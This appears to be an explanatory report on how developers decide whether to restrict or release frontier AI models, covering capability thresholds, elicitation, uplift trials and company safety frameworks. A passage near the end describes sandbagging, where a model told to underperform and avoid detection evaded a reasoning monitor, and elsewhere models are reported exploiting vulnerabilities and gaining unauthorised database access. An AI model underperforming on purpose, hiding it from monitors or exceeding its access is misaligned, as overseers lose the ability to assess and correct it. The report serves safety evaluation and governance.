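# Deciding whether to restrict an AI model or release it with monitoring: capability testing, thresholds and safeguards

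## What is being decided, and the terms it uses

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. It can write software, answer scientific questions and, with the right tools, carry out long tasks under little supervision. Before releasing one, a company has to decide who may use the model and under what conditions, without knowing everything the model can do. A model's abilities come from training on very large amounts of data rather than being programmed individually, so the developer learns what they are by testing the model. Amodei (2023), who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* that general improvement is predictable but the arrival of a particular skill is not. He compared this to a car industry in which any new car might turn out to have a dangerous power, such as supersonic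 speed.

The developer has four options. In an ordinary release, anyone may use the model under standard terms. A monitored release is also open to the public, but the developer monitors how people use the model, blocks dangerous activity, and acts against the accounts responsible. Under restricted access, only vetted users or organisations can use the model, or some of its abilities. The last option is to withhold the model. The developer can also combine these options, for example by releasing a model to everyone with monitoring while keeping its strongest cybersecurity functions for vetted customers.

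Companies' own policies divide the options differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares a dozen of these policies. Naver, a South Korean internet company, deploys and monitors models that it rates low-risk. If it identifies a risk, it either limits the model to authorised users or withholds it until it has added safeguards. It does not deploy high-risk models at all. Meta's policy has no tier for vetted users. Meta releases moderate-risk models with mitigations, does not release high-risk ones, and stops developing critical-risk ones.

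### The order of the work

1. Fix the threshold. Before testing starts, the developer writes down the level of dangerous ability that would call for stronger safeguards.
2. Run first-pass tests. Testers give the model ordinary prompts and tasks, with little effort to improve its performance.
3. Add scaffolding. Testers put software around the model that lets it use tools, keep notes, retry and work through many steps, and they allow it more computing time.
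4. Fine-tune. Testers train the model further, for instance so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, and measure it again.
5. Judge the result. The developer compares the best performance it obtained with the threshold and decides whether the model has crossed it, or whether the evidence leaves that open.
6. Set safeguards to match the verdict, and test whether they work.
7. Choose the form of release from the four options above.
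8. Retest. New tools, further training or evidence from actual use can make the verdict out of date.

Real assessments are less orderly, and many stop early. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, describes developers starting with simple comparisons. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than an older model that was safe to release, the developer may not need to test further. Such a comparison is usually enough for a model well behind the frontier. Otherwise, testers look for the particular skill that experts regard as the bottleneck, such as coaching a beginner through laboratory work. The most resource-intensive method is to simulate a large part of a threat from start to finish, using people with and without access to the model. Developers often run these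 assessments in parallel or return to an earlier one.

The developer judges the model separately without safeguards at step 5 and with them at step 7. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* finds that most company policies also make this distinction, with one threshold for capabilities that could enable extreme harm and another for whether the safeguards make deployment or further training acceptable. So a model over the capability threshold may still go on general release if its safeguards are good enough.

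### Six terms

A *capability* is something a model can do, whether or not it does so when asked. A model that could find flaws in a bank's software but refuses to has the capability. The refusal offers limited protection, because people can find ways around it, and anyone with a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) may be able to remove it with further training.

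*Elicitation* means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of. Suppose a model fails a programming task when it has to answer in one go, then succeeds once testers let it run its code and correct the errors. The first score, though recorded accurately, understated what the model could do. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance a test recorded and the performance a determined user could obtain. Steps 3 and 4 are meant to narrow it.

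A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, described in words and set in advance, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. One example is the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. No single test measures that ability directly, so developers also need scores that indicate it.

*Uplift* is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with the model than with only the other means available. Suppose 5 of 100 beginners complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure using textbooks and a search engine, and 20 of another 100 complete it when they also have the model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. A model may provide no uplift if the alarming facts it gives are already in textbooks.

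*Safeguards* are measures that reduce the risk from a model's capabilities. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, setting access rules and protecting the weights from theft. Another safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. If the classifier stops most dangerous requests but a persistent user can sometimes get an answer by rephrasing, the harm that user might do is part of the residual risk. Many company policies call for an analysis of residual risk before release, or for a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a given deployment is acceptably safe.

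### Misuse, and harm that nobody asked for

A person can use a model to do harm, or the model can take harmful actions that no one requested. When Anthropic (2023) introduced the first company policy of this kind, it distinguished deliberate misuse, for example by terrorists, from destruction by models acting on their own against their designers' intent.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives an example of each in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), and the precautions differ. The misuse example is a model that could help someone develop a biological weapon. The developer must prevent every user, inside or outside the company, from getting that help, and must stop anyone from stealing the weights. The other example is a model that can acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. The developer must guard the weights against thieves and possibly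 against the model itself, and in the longer run needs good reason to believe the model has the intended aims.

This distinction affects the release decision. Vetting customers reduces misuse, but it does much less about a model that goes beyond its instructions, since that can happen while an honest customer is using it. The same capability can also contribute to both kinds of harm. For example, a criminal could use a model's skill at breaking into computers, and an autonomous model could use that skill to get past a security barrier that it treats as an obstacle to its task.

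Bengio and colleagues add a third category, systemic risks, such as job losses across an economy. These risks come from the wide use of many AI systems, and testing one model before release can do little to assess them.

### If-then commitments

METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that developers write rules in advance for how they would act on test results. A developer would state which capabilities its current protections could not safely handle, how it would detect early signs of them, and what it would do if they appeared before better protections were ready, which included being prepared to pause. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

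Amodei was already describing an "if-then structure" that November. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR, explained it in detail for newcomers in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay deployment or development if it needs time to build them. In Karnofsky's main example, X is the ability to advise a malicious novice through producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Y requires that a determined user reliably fail to get such advice from the deployed model, and that a terrorist group be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy the model, or even store it.

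Part of the appeal was political. People who expected dangerous capabilities soon and people who expected them late or never could sign the same commitment, because it required safeguards only once the capability appeared and little beyond testing until then. The commitments also helped companies plan, since a security team could work towards a standard that it had to meet before a certain kind of model shipped. There is some evidence that this worked. By its own assessment, Anthropic's policy led it to build better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, and the company switched on the corresponding set of safeguards in May 2025.

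Karnofsky acknowledged that if-then commitments have limits. Nobody can fully rule out that a model has a given capability, and voluntary promises are unlikely to hold back companies racing for large commercial rewards. The commitments are also a poor fit for harm that builds up through many small incidents, where it may be better to watch for trouble and react.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds of this general kind, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Bengio and colleagues also report that twelve companies published or updated a framework during 2025. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six Seoul signatories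 that had not yet produced a policy, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

The twelve documents vary a good deal in substance, as METR's survey shows:

| Element | Policies that include it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation during testing | 7 |

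The bottom row is the most worrying because a threshold can't protect anyone if the tests miss the capability, and five of the twelve policies lack a commitment to look for a model's full ability.

Publishing a framework was once voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one that describes how they define and assess their thresholds. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that cover safety frameworks, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Developers still revise their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, and some revisions loosened earlier commitments.

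### Why capability is the trigger

A rule needs a measurable trigger. Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, is easier to measure than capability because a developer can estimate it before training begins. The EU's AI Act uses it to identify models that may pose systemic risk, with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, accept compute as a first filter for deciding which models deserve closer inspection, but reject it as grounds for approving or refusing a release.

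Models can improve without more training compute. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to better data, optimisation and new model designs. Developers can also get better answers by letting a model calculate for longer when it responds, and a count of training compute leaves that out. A rule based on training compute alone would therefore miss some small, dangerous models. It would also trigger tests of large, harmless ones, as Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* warns.

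In principle, a developer could set its limit on risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, as other industries do. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. But aviation has long records of how parts fail, and AI developers have no comparable history for a model that helps a novice make a weapon. Koessler and colleagues consider risk limits ideal but think current risk estimates are too unreliable to base decisions on. They recommend that companies use a risk limit to help choose the capability threshold, then rely mainly on that threshold to make decisions.

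Waiting for harm would supply firmer evidence, and some of that evidence now exists. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Incidents like these are a good reason to retest a model, but waiting for them is a poor way to guard against the worst cases, such as a model helping to cause a pandemic. Some harms would happen too fast to stop or could not be undone, and strong safeguards can take a long time to build. A developer also cannot recall model weights it has published.

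Capability is only a stand-in for risk, because the amount of harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, what else they have access to, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues say companies have mostly considered whether a capability could lead to disaster and paid less attention to how likely that is, which can make a threshold stricter than it needs to be. They nonetheless see a strong reason to fix limits beforehand, since a company with a finished product has every incentive to find its risk acceptable. Once a limit is fixed, the developer instead gains from a low test result, which it can easily get by not testing very hard.

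## Setting the threshold before testing begins

To set a useful threshold, a developer works back from a harm to a test score. It names a harm severe enough to plan for, traces the steps an attacker would have to complete, and finds the step that stops most attackers today. It then describes the ability that would get someone past that step and chooses tests and scores that would reveal that ability. A developer that instead starts from a test it already has and picks a score that looks alarming will struggle to explain how the score relates to actual harm.

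### From a harm to an ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI closely tracks a type of capability if its risk meets five criteria. The capability must plausibly lead to harm, the harm must be severe, and OpenAI must be able to build tests that measure the risk. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet all five criteria. OpenAI is still studying nuclear and radiological threats.

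Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google analyses the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm. It then defines each threshold, called a Critical Capability Level, as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need for one of those paths. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta holds workshops with experts to identify catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them, and it distinguishes high-skill from low-skill attackers. For each scenario, it identifies the capabilities that would make the attack possible.

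There is a mathematical reason to look for the bottleneck. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, treat an attack as a chain of stages, all of which must succeed. If p<sub>1</sub> is the chance of completing the first stage, p<sub>2</sub> the chance of completing the second after the first, and so on, the chance of completing the whole attack is

P = p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>k</sub>

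In an invented example, an attack has four stages that must all succeed: planning (a 50% chance of success), materials (20%), laboratory work (5%) and delivery (20%). The whole attack succeeds one time in 1,000. A model that made planning certain to succeed would double the attack's chance of success to one in 500. A model that raised the chance of success in the laboratory from 5% to 50% would increase the attack's chance of success tenfold, to one in 100. A threshold set on planning advice would therefore catch many models that add very little danger.

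The formula underestimates the danger when an attacker has several possible routes and the analyst considers only one. Two independent routes with a 20% chance of success each give a 36% chance that at least one works. Bottlenecks also change over time. Anterola and colleagues point to laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design, which could allow software to overcome a barrier that now requires physical skill.

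In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI hypothesises that laboratory skill is one of the main bottlenecks for a novice pursuing a known biological threat. It stresses troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up by doing the work, and its tests for novices concentrate on those. For an expert pursuing a new threat, the bottlenecks it names include creative ideas and the design of new pathogens. These remain hypotheses, and if an attacker could hire a skilled technician, the troubleshooting tests would measure a barrier that no longer mattered.

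For cybersecurity, OpenAI starts with three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. For each, it asks whether the model reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs.

### The wording companies use

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. Google published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025, and Meta's framework is also in its second version. The table paraphrases their thresholds.

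| Level | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI research and control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Equals a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Fully automates AI research |
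| Google, Critical Capability Level | Helps actors with low to medium resources, adding expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI |
| Google, Tracked Capability Level | Helps the same actors, with a material risk of significant but not severe harm | None | Has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control |
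| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons, or replaces the scarce experts needed for new ones | None | Could carry out sabotage where people rely on it heavily, replaces all Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |
| Meta | Contributes substantially to a scenario that could end in catastrophe | The same | The same, for loss of control |

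OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do, while Google and Meta define theirs by the harm that would result, which means also estimating who would use the model and how much damage they would cause. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a model could meet OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity without reaching Google's. Google also has an exploratory threshold for manipulation, which covers models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

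A claim that a model adds danger needs a baseline for comparison. For biology, OpenAI's High level uses the tools available in 2021. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons gives, as an example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the date makes sense because, if each company compared its new model with whatever was already on sale, a long series of models could each add a little danger without any of them crossing the threshold.

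Google added its Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026 to cover significant risks that appear below its main thresholds. OpenAI had earlier removed its lower levels. Its original framework had four levels, from Low to Critical, and version 2 kept only High and Critical, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* ties to specific commitments. A commentary titled *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that the lower levels had helped people compare models on a scale. Removing them is a real loss to outsiders, who see no change in a model's level until it reaches High.

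Cybersecurity has the widest gaps. In January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* listed seven companies with cyber thresholds: Anthropic, Amazon, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had not specified any, and xAI relied on a basic refusal policy while it planned further thresholds. Anthropic's inclusion is debatable because its policy at the time described a dangerous cyber capability but left the exact threshold undecided. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic dropped the cyber category in February 2026.

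OpenAI's wording may change soon. On 18 August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Three months later, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still used High and Critical. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, is a separate document about legal compliance and may define catastrophic risk differently.

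### Turning words into a score

None of this wording specifies what score a tester should look for. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and asks for a strong argument instead. It admits the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Meta has no fixed set of tests either. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's framework defines each level without giving details of the tests.

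OpenAI publishes the numbers in its system cards, the reports it issues with new models. They are indicative thresholds: a score above one is a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The Astra card includes these:

| Level | What the test asks for | How OpenAI chose the score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Answers to 322 virology troubleshooting questions | 80th percentile of experts, estimated from 36 virologists | 31% |
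| High | Corrections to faulty versions of published laboratory protocols (108 questions) | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% |
| High | Corrections to errors in unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 80th percentile of 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4% |
| High | Answers to 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Score of the experts' most common answers | 80% |
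| Critical | Predictions of how mutations change a human protein's function | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts | 0.60 (1 is perfect) |
| Critical | Predictions and rankings of unpublished virus–host measurements | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts | 0.75 on a composite score |
| Critical (retiring) | DNA designs that outperform those from a free program | A survey of 20 experts and OpenAI's own specialists | Wins 90% of comparisons |

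The virology figure comes from a study by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk. The study's 36 experts averaged 22.1%, and the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31%. The scores are low because an answer earns credit only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. A model that scores 31% therefore does better than about four-fifths of the experts, even though it gets more than two-thirds of the questions wrong.

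An expert percentile has the advantage of being based on real people's test scores. But the High level is about whether a *novice* could create a threat with the model's help, and a model that answers like a good virologist may or may not be able to coach a beginner through practical work. The definition of High also doesn't explain the choice of the 80th percentile. If OpenAI had used the average expert score, the virology threshold would have been about 22%. Some of the expert groups are also very small. In a group of 12 scientists, the 80th percentile falls between the third- and fourth-highest scores, so a different 12 could easily have produced a different threshold.

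The 80% threshold on the multiple-choice test is based on the experts' most common answer to each question. Pooling answers this way filters out individual mistakes, so the group can score higher than a typical member. The threshold is therefore harder to meet than one based on a single expert working alone, although a single expert's help might be enough for a novice.

When there is no human baseline, OpenAI asks experts what score should cause concern. It calls the task difficult and its results preliminary. The experts have to judge how well a model must predict the behaviour of a harmless protein before it could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, and they have no past cases to check their answer against. A survey can show how far they agree, but they may all be wrong. For a test of virus evolution in bacteria, OpenAI combined the survey with a statistical baseline built from earlier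 mutations, which at least ties the threshold to data.

Comparing a model with existing software avoids the need for human volunteers. In the DNA test, OpenAI set the threshold at a 90% win rate because the rival program was simple and widely available, so a model that narrowly beat it would add little. But another program scored the designs, and a model could do well by exploiting that program's mistakes. OpenAI is replacing the test with ones that use laboratory measurements.

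Uplift trials match the wording of the thresholds most closely. Anterola and colleagues report that for one such trial Anthropic set the threshold in advance at twice the score of people working without the model. Claude Opus 4 reached 1.82 times that score and Opus 4.5 reached 1.97 times. The samples were small and the figures came without confidence intervals, so it is unclear whether Opus 4.5's true ratio was below the threshold. These trials are also hard for outsiders to repeat.

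OpenAI's framework defines the Critical threshold for cybersecurity by two conditions rather than a single score. OpenAI judged Astra against them using benchmarks and trials run by experts, and concluded that the model met the threshold. This approach suits a capability with many parts, but it leaves more room for disagreement than a single score does.

With any of these methods, it matters whether the threshold was set before the results were known. The wording of the Critical level had been public for more than a year when Astra arrived, so OpenAI could not have fitted it to Astra's results. The numerical thresholds for the replacement biology tests, however, appeared in the same document as Astra's scores. OpenAI says it had been working on those tests before it began testing Astra, but readers cannot confirm that it chose each threshold before seeing a score. Publishing the thresholds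 before testing, or lodging them with an outside body, would settle the question.

### How much warning to allow

Safeguards take time to build, so a developer also needs an alert threshold, a lower score that leaves time to prepare them. Google sets alert thresholds to flag a model that might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. It can base them on test results, expert opinion and other evidence. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level and draws up a response plan.

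The margin has to cover the progress models will make before the next test, plus the progress they will make while the developer finishes its safeguards. It also has to allow for the elicitation gap.

Results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network give an idea of how large the margin should be. In figures that Anterola and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 4.5 completed an average of 11 steps in November 2025, Opus 4.6 completed 16 in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 in April, a gain of about two steps a month. At that pace, a company that retested every three months and needed another three to prepare would need a margin of roughly 13 steps. Mythos Preview was the first of these models to finish the whole attack in any run, so the alert threshold should have been about nine steps, 13 below its average of 22. Opus 4.5 was already past that threshold in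 November, five months before Mythos Preview.

This calculation was made in hindsight and uses only three models, but it shows why an alert threshold needs a measure that rises gradually. The number of complete attacks would have given no warning, because it went from zero for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to six out of ten for Mythos Preview.

On the same simulated network, raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A company that tests on the smaller budget should therefore set its alert threshold even lower. Google makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into using its models than it does itself, so it can use its own rate of progress as evidence.

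Google may lower its alert thresholds or test more often if progress speeds up. It may also revise an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the full level. Some flexibility is necessary because early thresholds are partly guesses. But a company in a hurry could use this flexibility to postpone an inconvenient warning, so it should publish its reasons whenever it raises a threshold.

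### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

Two releases in April 2026 show the difference a written threshold makes. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Anterola and colleagues compare the two on the 32-step attack. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity, which triggered the company's safeguard commitments. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues judge that it also met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to cross.

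The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's system card, while those for Mythos Preview come from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute first reported 3 completions out of 10 for Mythos Preview, which would nearly tie the two models, and then 6 out of 10 in a later evaluation. Even on the later count, the ranking is uncertain because there were so few attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5 and from about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview. If the models were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in six.

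This uncertainty doesn't affect the point about policy. Both models could sometimes complete the attack, but only OpenAI had promised in advance to act on that kind of ability. The 2 out of 10 result supported OpenAI's rating, but it wasn't a required score, because the definition of the High level mentions no such test. Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview even without a threshold, but outsiders had no written commitment to hold it to.

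### Testing a common minimum

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for all companies. A model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of complete attacks on the simulated network was distinguishable from zero in tests with a budget of 100 million tokens, fixed software and a number of attempts chosen in advance. Both April models would have crossed this threshold, while the four earlier models in the comparison, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, completed no attacks.

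The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that the verdict doesn't depend on one lucky run. The requirement doesn't achieve this, because the specified Clopper–Pearson method puts the lower end above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. A single success in ten attempts would still trigger the rule.

Whether a model crosses the line therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 18% chance of crossing it in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would still fail to cross it in about a third of ten-attempt tests. One fix would be to require the lower end of the model's interval to exceed a meaningful rate, such as 5%. Mythos Preview would meet that requirement on either count, but GPT-5.5 would not, because the lower end of its interval is about 3%. Ten attempts are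 too few for a rule meant to hold companies to the same standard.

The minimum would also soon be out of date. It separates the models of April 2026 from earlier ones, but once every new frontier model meets it, it will no longer help anyone choose between safeguards. The authors recognise this and propose higher levels for finding unknown flaws and for attacking hardened targets. They do not think companies can yet agree on an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level, since neither Google nor Anthropic has one for cybersecurity.

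To explain why the minimum matters, the paper estimates expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage from each success. The authors calculate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion of cyber harm a year. This figure does not subtract any harm prevented by defenders' use of AI. Some 73% of it comes from low-skill crime such as phishing, and removing that share would still leave about $18 billion. The authors chose most of the inputs themselves and describe them as illustrative. They say the proposed minimum does not depend on the dollar figures.

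In biology, the method produces no usable minimum. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that there is almost no record from which to estimate success rates, and no existing test combines coverage of the whole process, room for higher scores and validation by several organisations. For AI research, the paper suggests a minimum of progress at five times the normal rate for three months. That would produce 12 extra months of progress, the same gain as Anthropic's threshold of double the normal rate for a year. The proposed minimum is less strict in one respect, because a company could double its pace for a year without crossing it.

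California can penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks, but not for failing to meet a standard shared across companies. Outsiders could run the network test today, though no regulator could yet act on the result.

### Too low or too high

A threshold that is too low triggers expensive safeguards for models that add little danger. Biologists and security researchers get more refusals, and defenders may lose a tool that would have helped them fix security flaws. Google has said that for models that reach its capability threshold for cyber, the innovation lost by applying its strongest protections for model weights would probably outweigh the benefits.

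A low threshold can also weaken the commitment attached to it. Anthropic's earlier threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" certain threat actors. In April 2026, as Anterola and colleagues recount, Anthropic acknowledged that many existing models met this wording when read literally. It said this reading did not match the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the text. By July, the policy's threshold was instead whether a model could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds of people. The new wording is more precise and specifies the bottleneck. But it came after models had arguably crossed the old threshold, and an outsider would find it hard to tell this kind of correction from a company moving a threshold to avoid being constrained by it.

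If the threshold is too high, people may come to harm before the safeguards exist. California law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under the law but below the level for which OpenAI designs its thresholds, although the company says its wider safety measures also cover smaller harms.

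If the harm would be irreversible, a developer who is unsure where to set the threshold should set it lower, because it can loosen an unnecessary safeguard within days. A lower threshold is less burdensome if reaching it triggers lighter measures, as with Google's Tracked Capability Levels.

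## First tests: the model as it stands

First-pass tests, also called naive testing, give the model only ordinary prompts. Most are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can run and mark quickly. Because these tests are cheap, a developer can run them on every new model and keep slow, expensive work, such as trials with human volunteers, for the models that need it.

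Frontier Model Forum describes how developers sort models this way. They may start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the early results come close to a level of concern. A model far below the threshold can beat its predecessor by a few points without triggering further tests, since even a large measurement error would not put it over, but the same gain could matter close to the threshold. Many developers also decide in advance that a certain rise in score, or a certain length of time, will trigger fuller testing even if the model still seems far from the threshold. When in doubt, they may test more models than necessary, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than running an unneeded test.

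A high score is stronger evidence of what a model can do than a low score is of what it can't. Breaking into a well-designed test system shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or it may have refused, run out of time or lacked a tool. OpenAI therefore describes its test results as a lower bound on what its models can do.

A low score helps to clear a model only alongside other evidence, such as a comparison with an older, safe model that took the same test under the same conditions. Even that comparison can miss a new kind of ability. For instance, a model that can interpret laboratory images when the older one couldn't might help a beginner with lab work, even if it scores below the most capable models on general benchmarks.

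### Why a score can be too low

Refusals are a particular problem in biology. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the questions that best measure dangerous knowledge look like dangerous requests. Under ordinary marking, a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

The answer format can also hide knowledge. SecureBio found strong biological reasoning in its tests of GPT-5.5, but the model sometimes made simple errors, such as wrong indentation in a script it submitted. All-or-nothing marking, as on the virology test, hides partial knowledge.

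The effect of missing tools depends on the test. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model scored about 68% on World-Class Biology, which tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, both with and without Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents. Tools matter far more for designing a protein or searching a large program for flaws.

A low turn limit can change how models rank as well as how they score. The Next Web reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialist version, on a cybersecurity test with a 300-turn limit, but that the gap narrowed at 600 turns.

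A model can score poorly because of a fault in the test or the equipment. OpenAI stopped using one set of AI research problems after finding that some were impossible to solve under the test conditions. On SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether models can find flaws in browser software, the public marking program could not accurately trace a flaw to its cause, which capped the scores. OpenAI added a second AI agent to check the marking. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had completed 11 tests on a simulated network when an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. A score of 11 out of 12 would wrongly count that interruption as the model's failure.

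A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence that it sandbags unprompted. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably.

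This makes a small drop in score harder to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries about sandbagging in Astra's successor, whose scores on the High-level biology tests slipped slightly while it showed more signs of recognising evaluations. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model gained about three points on virology and lost ground on two other knowledge tests. Ordinary variation between models could also produce that pattern.

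### Correcting for refusals

Suppose a test has *n* questions, of which the model answers *c* correctly and refuses *r*. There are three ways to calculate the score:

- Count refusals as wrong: *c* / *n*
- Leave refusals out, as SecureBio does: *c* / (*n* − *r*)
- Count refusals as right, as OpenAI does for its adjusted score: (*c* + *r*) / *n*

How refusals are counted decides whether Astra scores above or below the indicative threshold of 80% on the test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, so its unadjusted score is 63.33%, well below the threshold. OpenAI's adjusted score is 90%, well above it. That corresponds to 54 out of 60, so Astra must have refused 16 questions, or held back part of the answer, and got 6 wrong. Leaving out the refusals gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

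OpenAI's adjusted score is an upper bound because it counts all 16 refused questions as correct. Astra needed 10 of them to reach 80%. It was right on 86% of the questions it did answer, and at that rate it would have got about 14 of the 16. Random guessing among the four options would have got about 4, for a total score of 70%. Astra would therefore probably have passed, unless the refused questions were much harder than the rest, which is possible because the most specialised questions may also look the most dangerous.

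The upper bound applies only to this test as OpenAI ran it. With better tools or more time, Astra might have corrected some of its 6 wrong answers. Any refusal that OpenAI fails to recognise also still counts as wrong.

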